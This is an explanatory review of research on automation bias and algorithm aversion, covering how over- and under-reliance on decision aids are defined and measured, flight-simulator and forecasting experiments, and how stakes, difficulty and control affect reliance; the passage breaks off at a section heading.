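# Automation Bias and Algorithm Aversion: How Stakes and Task Difficulty Affect Reliance on AI Decision Aids

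## What are automation bias and algorithm aversion, and how are they measured?

Automation bias is the mistake of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting or discounting an algorithm despite evidence that it is better than the alternative. Both terms apply to decision aids, which range from simple formulas to chatbots and give advice while a person makes the final decision. Research on automation bias began largely with pilots and their instruments, while research on algorithm aversion grew out of work on forecasting and clinical judgment.

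Automation bias and algorithm aversion push people in opposite directions when an AI system disagrees with them. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. The taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail identify the aircraft. Suppose a cadet answers "ours". An AI system that, according to the instructions, has been extensively tested on this task then classifies the aircraft as hostile. The cadet can keep the first answer or switch.

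A researcher who knew only the work on automation bias would expect the cadet to switch to the system's answer, since time is short and deferring takes less effort than looking again. One who knew only the work on algorithm aversion would expect the cadet to hold firm, particularly after seeing the system make an error. The cadet's choice alone doesn't show which mistake, if any, occurred. Switching is correct if the aircraft is hostile, and the cadet may hold firm out of distrust of the system or confidence in what they saw.

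### What the terms cover

Automation bias takes two forms. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when the cadet abandons a correct answer of "ours" because the system recommended "hostile". An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an operator overlooks an aircraft in plain view on the screen because no alarm has sounded. Kahn and colleagues could observe only commission errors because their respondents answered first and could revise only after receiving a recommendation. Any experiment that always provides advice is likewise unable to measure omission errors.

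Algorithm aversion has no settled meaning. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, collected 24 definitions from papers published between 2015 and 2021, and the definitions differ on what a person must do to count as averse. For some authors, preferring advice from a human is enough. Commerford and co-authors (2019) apply the term only when people discount a computer's advice more heavily than identical advice from a person. De-Arteaga and co-authors (2020) reserve it for ignoring a tool's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested something close to this when they introduced the term in 2015, although later writers often cite them for a general dislike of algorithms.

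Filiz and colleagues use the strictest definition, under which people are averse only if they know that the algorithm is more likely to succeed and that rejecting it lowers their expected gain, but reject it anyway. Someone who prefers a doctor's diagnosis to a program's without knowing which is more accurate is averse under the loosest definition but not under this one. The strict definition has the advantage of identifying a mistake, whereas looser ones may identify only a preference. But it fits few situations outside a laboratory, because people there rarely learn exact success rates, such as 70% for the algorithm and 60% for the expert. A workable definition has to be slightly looser. It should require evidence that the algorithm is better, though not necessarily a stated percentage, and should include discounting the algorithm's advice as well as refusing it.

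Algorithm appreciation is the opposite of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the term for cases where people give advice more weight when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm than when the same advice is labelled as coming from a person. It differs from automation bias because it compares responses to two sources, and a person can favour the algorithm's advice over the human's and still give it less weight than it deserves.

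These terms all describe behavior rather than feelings. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat reliance as an action and trust as a state of mind. The two often differ, since people may use a system they partly distrust to save time. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of how respondents would act on a recommendation.

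### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

Any single piece of advice has four possible outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct use | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe outcomes, whatever their cause. Kahn and colleagues use stronger labels. They code following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion, but concede that the second is only a proxy, because a respondent may keep an answer out of general confidence in it.

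Calibrated reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the person can tell. That qualification matters when a user can't tell an aid's good advice from its bad. If the aid is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the user alone would be right in 60, the user's best policy is to follow the aid every time. This produces five cases of over-reliance, all of them reasonable. Following wrong advice is bias only if the person had reason to doubt it or could have checked it with worthwhile effort. Kahn and colleagues allow for this by leaving their harder rounds out when they count errors. In some of those rounds, they hid one of the three features completely, so nobody could verify the recommendation.

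Rejecting a system's correct output likewise doesn't by itself establish algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane. This was under-reliance, but it is harder to establish that it was algorithm aversion, because the crew was under extreme stress and might have dismissed the same information from a human colleague.

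A fuller classification also records what the person thought before receiving advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found two main approaches, each used in ten of them. If someone is wrong at first, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, the older approach counts this as over-reliance. The newer one, which Schemmer and co-authors introduced in 2023, does not count it as reliance, because the advice changed nothing. It includes only cases where the person and the aid disagree and one of them is right. The newer approach better measures how advice affects people's decisions, but researchers cannot use it when the advice is on the screen from the start, because it requires the person's initial answer.

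### Choosing, switching and weighting

In the simplest measure, the experimenter offers people an algorithm and a human and counts how many pick each, as Filiz and colleagues did with algorithms and human experts. The result is easy to read, but it depends heavily on who the human is. Logg and colleagues asked participants to guess a man's weight from a photograph and then pick an adviser, and 39 of 52 picked an algorithm over another participant. In a different task, the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. The result is also harder to interpret when the human is an expert because, as Logg and colleagues point out, no clear standard exists for how much weight a single expert deserves. A patient who sides with a doctor against a computer may therefore be making no error.

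Switching is the natural measure for tasks with only a few possible answers. The person answers, sees the advice and answers again. The switching rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines a narrower measure, the switch fraction, as the number of switches to the system's answer divided by the number of decisions on which the person and the system initially disagreed.

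An invented example shows how much the denominator matters. Someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an aid. In 70, the person's first answer matches the advice, and they keep it. In the other 30, it differs from the advice, and they switch six times.

- The agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the aid's, is 76%.
- The switch fraction is 6 out of 30, or 20%.
- The share of all decisions that changed is 6%.

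The first figure suggests heavy reliance and the last suggests almost none. In the 30 disagreements, the aid was right 20 times and the person 10 times. The person switched to right advice in 4 of the 20 cases and to wrong advice in 2 of the 10. Both rates are 20%, so there is no sign that the person could tell right advice from wrong. This is why Raees and Papangelis argue that neither agreement nor switching shows whether reliance was appropriate. The newer approach reports responses to right and wrong advice separately. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the right answer, here 20%. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept the first answer, here 80%.

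The same problem arises in real data. Kahn and colleagues report automation bias in 3.9% of the cadets' trials and 9.0% of those in a comparison sample of young, university-educated members of the public. But these percentages include all the trials they analysed, and in about half of those the advice was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. For only the trials with wrong advice, they use a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

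Their figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4% and 45.1%, need even more caution. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in about 44% of rounds, which makes roughly 519 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. It counts 229 trials as rejections of correct advice, but the cadets can have received correct advice in only about 258. A rejection rate of nearly nine in ten is hard to believe unless many of these cadets had kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

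For numerical estimates researchers use weight on advice, which comes from the judge-advisor design. A participant (the judge) makes an estimate, receives someone else's estimate as advice, and gives a final one. Then:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and the final estimate is 130, the weight is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5, because the person moved halfway to the advice. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. The measure captures partial influence, which a count of switches would miss. However, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the weight can fall below 0 or above 1 and becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 102 and the final estimate is 105, the weight is 2.5, although the person barely moved.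 Logg and colleagues reset values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.4 may come from everybody moving 40% of the way to the advice, or from 40% of people adopting it outright and the rest ignoring it.

All of these measures require a distinct recommendation, and judging whether reliance was appropriate also requires a right answer. Chatbot conversations often have neither. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a chatbot may argue for both options, or be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and that its influence builds up over many turns. They suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final version, and whether users click on sources. Researchers could learn a good deal about chatbot use this way, but the results will be hard to compare with measures such as weight on advice.

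### People discount everyone's advice

People underweight advice in general, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The usual benchmark is 0.5, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates tends to cancel out some of the error in each. The average weight was 0.32 when experimenters described the adviser unfavourably, 0.37 when they described the adviser neutrally and 0.48, still below the benchmark, when they described the adviser favourably. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower. One explanation for the discounting is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind anyone else's.

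An experiment without a human adviser for comparison cannot establish aversion to algorithms as such. A participant who sticks to a first guess against the advice of a better algorithm may distrust algorithms, or may just overrate their own judgment, as people commonly do.

In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people estimated the weight of a person in a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", one pound below the true figure. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from other people. This difference shows algorithm appreciation, but both groups also under-relied on the advice, since on average they moved less than halfway towards a nearly perfect estimate. If the researchers had run only the algorithm condition, they could have reported the same behaviour as aversion.

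Choosing and weighting may also involve different mental processes. People can recognise that another judgment is probably better and still prefer to act on their own intuition, so they can endorse an adviser in one question and disregard it in the next. When one experiment reports aversion and another reports appreciation, the first thing to compare is what participants had to do in each.

### Stakes, difficulty and the cost of checking

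"Stakes" means how much someone gains or loses by the outcome. Experiments differ in who that person is and whether the gain or loss is real. Filiz and colleagues described consequences for third parties, some of them grave, while every participant could earn the same few euros. Kahn and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a military setting, and the cadets' actual reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points for completing the survey. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the stakes were real money, and the researchers separately recorded how often people asked for AI advice, how often they declined to answer and how often they were correct. Recording these separately matters because stakes may affect whether people seek advice at all, and an experiment that gives everyone advice cannot detect that effect.

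Describing a catastrophe to participants or offering them a real two-dollar bonus poorly reproduces the stakes a surgeon or pilot faces. Participants lose nothing if they make a mistake in the described scenario, even though the description conveys how serious the matter is. The bonus gives them a reason to be accurate but little reason to be afraid of getting it wrong.

Task difficulty is how likely a person is to get the answer wrong without help. Researchers can check it directly. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people to estimate the size of crowds in photographs and confirmed that participants were less accurate, less confident and slower on the harder pictures. Verification effort, by contrast, is the time and work needed to check whether advice is right. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but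 checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. A crowd photograph is hard both to estimate and to check, because checking means counting heads. In the aircraft rounds with a hidden feature, the picture was harder to classify and the advice was also impossible to verify, so a change in behaviour could have come from either.

The difference between how hard a task is and how hard the advice is to check affects what counts as a mistake. Raees and Papangelis describe people as weighing the effort of reaching a correct decision against its value, so they are less likely to over-rely on AI when emailing their boss than when labelling the mood of a tweet. On this account, people have little excuse for following bad advice on a hard task if the advice is easy to check, but they may have a good excuse on an easy task if checking takes a lot of effort.

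## Why do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Airlines automated their cockpits largely to reduce human error, but by the mid-1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka had come to think that the new equipment was also causing errors. In *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996), they defined automation bias as using automated cues as a shortcut in place of an attentive search for information. For example, a pilot can check for an engine fire by comparing several instruments, or can skip that work and trust the warning system. The shortcut works when the system is right. When it is wrong, the pilot may act on a false warning, which is a commission error, or miss a fire that triggered no warning, which is an omission error.

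Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test with pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During the flight, the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, yet nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

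### The simulated-flight experiment

The pilots' behaviour did not show how people would have done without an automated system. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made that comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They had 80 students use a simplified flight simulator, and gave half of them a computer that monitored the instruments. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, the students had to use a joystick throughout each flight to keep a marker on a moving target, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

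Each student faced 100 such events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. The aid announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always right. Skitka's averages convert to the following numbers of errors per student.

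| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 3.9 | about 0 |
| All 100 | 11.3 | 16.3 |

Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of them followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

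In the 1999 study, students with the aid did better over all 100 events than students without it, because it helped them with the 88 events on which it was right. They did worse on the 12 on which it failed, and the abstract's statement that people without the aid outperformed those who had it is true only of those 12. The students with the aid averaged 88.7 out of 100, less than one point more than a student would have scored by obeying every prompt and never looking at a gauge. They caught between five and six of the aid's failures, but they also mishandled about five events on which it was right, which almost cancelled the gain.

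### From saving effort to looking away

The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, but they put both figures at about 82%. Blind faith is therefore a poor explanation for these results. Researchers have proposed four other mechanisms, which can operate together.

The simplest explanation is that following the machine saves effort. Watching four gauges takes continual attention. A prompt makes the watching seem unnecessary, so people start to wait for it instead of scanning for events themselves. Skitka's evidence for this is mixed. Students with the aid did not rate the task as easier or report putting in less effort, and they did no better with the joystick, where any saved effort could have helped.

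A second reason is that people credit the machine with better judgment than their own, which Skitka compares to deferring to an authority. When a prompt contradicts a gauge, people may conclude that they have misread the gauge, especially if they have not been following events closely. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. Their belief was correct on average, but they were wrong to apply it when a perfectly reliable gauge contradicted the aid.

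People may also share responsibility with a machine much as they do with colleagues. People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and Skitka suggests that they can respond to an aid as if it were another group member. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" tended to make more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). These correlations are substantial, but they come from 39 people who answered after the flights, and some may have been describing what they had just done.

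A follow-up with 144 students tested whether a second person would help. Half the crews had one member and half had two, and both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Shared responsibility could explain this, since each partner could leave the checking to the other or to the machine. The co-pilots may also have been too busy to help, because the experimenters had given them 75 multiplication problems as well.

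The last mechanism is that people gradually pay less attention to a machine that has long been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in 1993 with participants who did two manual tasks while an automated system monitored simulated engines. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures. When monitoring the system was their only task, participants noticed failures readily in both conditions.

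The habit of skipping checks tends to reinforce itself. When a person skips a check and the machine turns out to be right, skipping the next one feels safer. Even when the machine is wrong, the person may learn nothing, because someone who is not looking may never find out about the error.

### Complacency and bias

Researchers call this lapse in monitoring complacency. For years they studied it separately from automation bias, looking at complacency in people who supervise a machine and at bias in people who use its advice to make decisions. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. For example, an operator who misses a fault because no alarm sounded can be described as complacent or as having made an omission error, which is a form of automation bias.

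Commission errors are more complicated because people can take the same wrong action for different reasons. Some never look at the contradicting instrument. Others look but don't take in what it shows, or give it too little weight. Inattention explains why someone never looks, but not why someone reads the gauge correctly and trusts the prompt anyway, which is closer to deferring to the machine. An experiment that records only the final action can't distinguish these cases, and the 65% figure from the simulated flights doesn't distinguish them either.

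### Why a better aid can get less scrutiny

If reliable service draws attention away, then improving an aid has two effects. The aid fails less often, but its users catch a smaller share of the failures that remain. The number of errors that get through is:

uncaught errors = number of cases × share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice the user misses

Take three invented aids, each used for 1,000 cases by someone who accepts all its correct advice.

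| | Aid A | Aid B | Aid C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that is right | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Share the user misses | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Uncaught errors | 40 | 45 | 9 |

Users of aid C miss failures at more than twice the rate of users of aid A, but make fewer than a quarter as many errors overall. Because of this reliability paradox, researchers who looked only at the failures would conclude that C had made people perform worse, while those who counted all errors would conclude the opposite.

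Better advice can also leave people worse off overall. Aid B makes half as many wrong recommendations as Aid A, but its users miss more than twice the share of them. This danger is limited because users can't miss more errors than the aid makes. Users of Aid A miss 40 errors in 1,000 cases, so any aid that is wrong less than 4% of the time will lead to fewer errors, even if its users never check anything.

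The calculation counts every error as equally harmful. If each of aid C's nine uncaught errors did five times as much damage as one of aid A's, C would be the worse choice. That could happen if an aid's remaining failures came in rare emergencies, when its users were also out of practice.

### Is it wrong to follow an aid that is usually right?

A user who checks a reliable aid less often than an unreliable one may be behaving sensibly. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection to complacency research in 2000. Every check takes time from something else, so even an ideal operator will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. On their view, a missed failure proves complacency only if the person was checking too rarely.

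A simple rule makes the objection precise. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal this, *L* the loss from acting on wrong advice, and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose that a check catches nine errors in ten and that a mistake costs £100. If the aid is wrong 6% of the time, a check is worth up to £5.40. If the aid is wrong 1% of the time, it is worth up to 90 pence. A check that costs £2 makes sense with the worse aid and not with the better one. So the reliability paradox can arise among people who make no mistake at all.

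The objection applies strongly to the simulated flights. Checking a gauge took only a glance, but it drew attention away from a moving target. The students took part for course credit, and nobody came to harm if they pressed the wrong button, so they may have had little reason to check. The experiment shows that relying on an aid can lead to errors, but it leaves open whether the students were wrong to rely on it.

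The pilots are harder to excuse because, by their own standard, they relied on the message too much. They answered that leaving the engine running would be safer. In doing so, they rejected the argument that an engine fire is so dangerous that a pilot should act on any warning, since a large airliner can fly on its remaining engines. Their case is the better evidence for a bias, although it took place in a simulator and the pilots may have reasoned differently once the flight was over.

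A stronger test would vary the loss while holding the aid and the task constant. If people weigh the effort of checking against the possible loss, they should check more as the loss rises. If they have stopped checking without realising it, a larger loss may not change their behaviour.

### From cockpits to current AI

Later researchers looked for the same errors in other fields, particularly medicine. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 papers and called the bias "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields" (quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). They reported that clinicians abandoned a correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Pooled results suggested that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. For clinicians who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own, that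 would mean getting about 25 wrong.

These figures are for the clinical software of their time and are weak evidence of how often people defer to AI today. They also can't be compared directly with the 65% from the simulated flights, which covers only cases where the advice was wrong.

For newer systems, Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. They conclude that trust and task complexity are the main causes of automation bias, and that workload and time pressure add to it. Professional experience protects against it best, but not completely. People relied on an AI system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths first rather than its weaknesses. They were also more likely to accept wrong advice if they received it before forming their own view.

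Trust explains reliance less neatly than this summary suggests. In one of the reviewed studies, it accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance, whether appropriate or not. In another, people who were generally more trusting were less likely to follow advice, but trust in the particular situation made people more likely to follow it.

Three of the 35 studies in Romeo and Conti's review found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) had participants decide whether to renew teachers' contracts, and found that they were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Participants used the advice selectively to support what they already believed. Romeo and Conti reply that such studies miss people who express reluctance about AI but follow its wrong advice anyway. That is a fair point about some experts, but people can also over-rely on wrong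 advice because it matches a prior belief, without deferring to the machine. The review may also overstate how common the bias is, because it included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance.

Chatbots could strengthen several of the older mechanisms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that their fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the answer warrants, although none of the studies it reviewed tested this effect directly. There is some evidence that people follow a language model when it is wrong, including a randomised trial with physicians cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026).

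Past reliability is also a less dependable guide with current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI abilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well on some difficult tasks but fail on some simpler ones. A cockpit alarm does one job, so its record is evidence about its next warning. A chatbot's success with a hard proof is weaker evidence about how it will answer a different kind of question. People may generalise anyway. In an experiment reviewed by Romeo and Conti, Duan and co-authors (2024) found that users carry trust learned with one AI system over to others, which they rarely do with human colleagues.

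### Predictions for workload and stakes

This suggests that busier people will follow more wrong advice, because they have less time and attention to check it. In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera emphasized the effort that verification takes. In a 40-person experiment covered by Romeo and Conti, people's answers were closer to the AI system's when they had less time to decide. The effect depended on the task, however, and people resisted the advice more on spatial reasoning problems, even when time was short.

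The prediction about stakes is less clear, because it depends on why people follow the machine. People who skip checks to save effort should check more when a mistake would hurt them personally. Higher stakes will have less effect on people who regard the machine as the better judge, since they may think that deferring is the careful choice, and may have no effect on people whose attention has drifted. Serious decisions also often come with time pressure and heavy workloads, which make people more likely to defer. Researchers in this tradition would therefore not count on high stakes to protect people from a machine's errors.

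Romeo and Conti conclude, on thin evidence, that risk does not significantly influence automation bias. They point out that consumers over-rely on algorithms even for trivial choices, but this shows only that the bias can occur without high stakes. It does not show whether raising the stakes would reduce it. The only experiment on risk they discuss, by Sato and co-authors (2020), had 40 participants and an aid that was 70% reliable. People in the high-risk condition trusted the aid more, particularly under heavy load, but still monitored it effectively.

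## Why do people reject a machine that is better than they are?

Aviation researchers worried that people follow machines too readily, but psychologists who studied clinical judgment had long complained that people follow them too little. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing experts' predictions of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations with those of simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas consistently did better. Grove and co-authors (2000) later pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, regardless of the experts' experience. Many clinicians were hostile to such findings and kept trusting their own judgment, as Swofford and Champod (2021) recount in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*.

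Clinicians objected that a formula can't account for the individual patient or use qualitative information. In 1996 Grove and Meehl blamed the resistance mainly on poor scientific training, and partly on fear of unemployment. Both sides relied mostly on anecdote, because few researchers had tested when people reject an algorithm.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this question with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 participants in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They received real data about past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates on a combined measure of grades, standing with fellow students and early career success. The researchers had also built a statistical model that made the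 same predictions from the same data.

One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the true answer after each. A second group saw the model's predictions and the true answers. A third made their own predictions and also saw the model's, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then had to choose either their own predictions or the model's for all of the next ten applicants, and earned $1 for each chosen prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

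Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. But the model was far from perfect, missing by about 22 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for the participants. People who had seen its forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

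The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts. It also happened when people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, making nearly twice as much error as the model. In that task, a single forecast earned $1 if it was perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

People who had seen only the model's mistakes had some excuse for rejecting it, because they had learned that it was worse than they had hoped and nothing directly about the human forecaster. The people who saw both forecast are better evidence that rejecting the model was a mistake. Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people in this position (83%) saw the model beat the human during practice, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

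This result is not uniform. Judging by the sample sizes, about a third of the people who saw both forecasters in the first experiment had themselves done at least as well as the model. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only people who had seen the model win, the effect remained statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. The effect was also weaker in the two airline experiments, where the model had its biggest lead. Converted to correlations, the effects of seeing both forecasters were 0.12 and 0.15 in those experiments, compared with 0.38 and 0.23 in the two admissions experiments. The tasks differed in other ways too, but seeing an algorithm perform probably puts people off it less when its advantage is clear.

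These findings don't show that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the control groups, who had seen no forecasts, chose the model more often than the human. The wording of the paper that named "algorithm aversion" is partly responsible for this common misreading, because its abstract defines the term as choosing a human over a better algorithm and only afterwards reports that seeing errors makes this more likely. Some participants did reject the model without having seen it err, so seeing errors can't be the whole explanation.

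*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) reports that few researchers have repeated the experiment's before-and-after design. Similar studies mostly support its findings. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that after one round of bad advice, people cut the weight they gave to an algorithm considerably more than the weight they gave to a human expert. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) followed 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days. Reliance on the algorithm again fell faster after errors than reliance on human advice. Several other experiments found that people learn to rely on an algorithm when they see it predict accurately.

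Gill and colleagues had people play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors with advice from an algorithm. Players used the advice too little, particularly after early errors, but relied on it more after early successes. Those who rejected advice tended to reject it again in the next round, even though they saw after every round how the advice would have turned out. Lack of feedback helps to sustain the habit of trusting a machine, but the habit of ignoring one can persist even when people get feedback.

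### Why do a machine's errors count for more?

One explanation is that people expect so much of machines that even a good algorithm disappoints them. In the larger of the two airline experiments, people in the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2. People who had seen the model work guessed that it would get 15 right, still more than double the actual number.

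In 1986, Hillel Einhorn proposed a bolder version of this idea, in which people accept that an algorithm will err but believe a human might be perfect. Dietvorst and colleagues found little support for it. Every group they asked thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction. Even among participants who thought this, 55% of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. So a belief in human perfection doesn't explain why people relied on themselves instead, though high expectations of the model may explain why they lost confidence in it.

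People may also expect a machine to keep making the same kind of error. Participants thought that the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) likewise attributes the loss of trust after an error partly to doubt about whether algorithms can learn.

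Participants did not improve much with practice, though their reasoning is sensible. In the second experiment, everyone made 15 practice forecasts with feedback and missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles. They missed by 28.6 over the next ten forecasts, which they made for money. The model missed by about 22.6 in both rounds. People with years of practice and prompt feedback might learn more from their mistakes, but the studies that Grove and co-authors pooled give little reason to assume so.

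The clinicians' complaint that a formula cannot fit the individual case also appeared in the experiments. Participants thought the human was better at treating each case individually when the cases were students, but not when they were states, so their doubt seems to concern people in particular. Marketers and doctors can try to address it by describing an algorithm as taking individual characteristics into account, which *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists among the remedies that researchers have developed.

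Sometimes the doubt is justified. A formula can be wrong about a patient whose circumstances are rare in the data used to build it, or when an expert has information that the formula doesn't use. Fildes and co-authors (2009) studied experts who adjusted computer forecasts in supply-chain companies, and found that large adjustments made the forecasts more accurate while small ones were unnecessary. The experts presumably made large changes when they had new information, such as a coming promotion, and small ones out of habit. Participants in the admissions experiments could not justify their doubt this way, because they had the same information as the model.

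### A small amount of control

People may dislike being unable to change a formula's output, even when the restriction does no harm. Someone who agrees to use the output unchanged gives up the chance to step in when it looks wrong. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether giving back a little of that control would make people more willing to use the formula. The working-paper version reports four experiments.

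In the first experiment, 288 people predicted high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They learned beforehand that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule any 10 of its 20 forecasts, 73% did.

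A later experiment with 816 people online varied how much control they had.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

The row for 2 percentiles is the most informative. Such a small adjustment can do little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5 percentiles, so a wish for accuracy is a poor explanation for why so many more people accepted the model. A dislike of having no say at all would explain it better. But some other kinds of control may not work as well. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) cites experiments in which control over an algorithm's process or output reduced aversion, but control over its inputs did not.

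A fourth experiment, with 818 people, examined reactions to the model after use. Some participants had to accept its forecasts for the first ten students, while others could adjust them. After participants learned how far off the forecasts had been, satisfaction and confidence in the method fell more among those who could not make adjustments, although their forecasts were at least as accurate as the other group's. Participants then chose how to forecast the next ten students. Among those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not.

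In that second round, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the model alone (18.2). People who adjusted the forecasts freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied only on themselves missed by 24.5. People picked their own methods, so the more careful ones may have ended up in the more accurate groups. Still, the cap stops anyone from straying far from a good forecast. In an airline version of the task, where people could overrule ten forecasts by any amount, many more chose the model, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

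These experiments also complicate the claim that people reject algorithms because they have seen them err. In the first three, most people who could not adjust the model turned it down before seeing any forecasts. The researchers had told them its average error, which may have been enough to put them off. Without a group who received the same offer from another person, we can't use the 32% and 47% to distinguish aversion to algorithms from ordinary overconfidence.

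### When people prefer the algorithm

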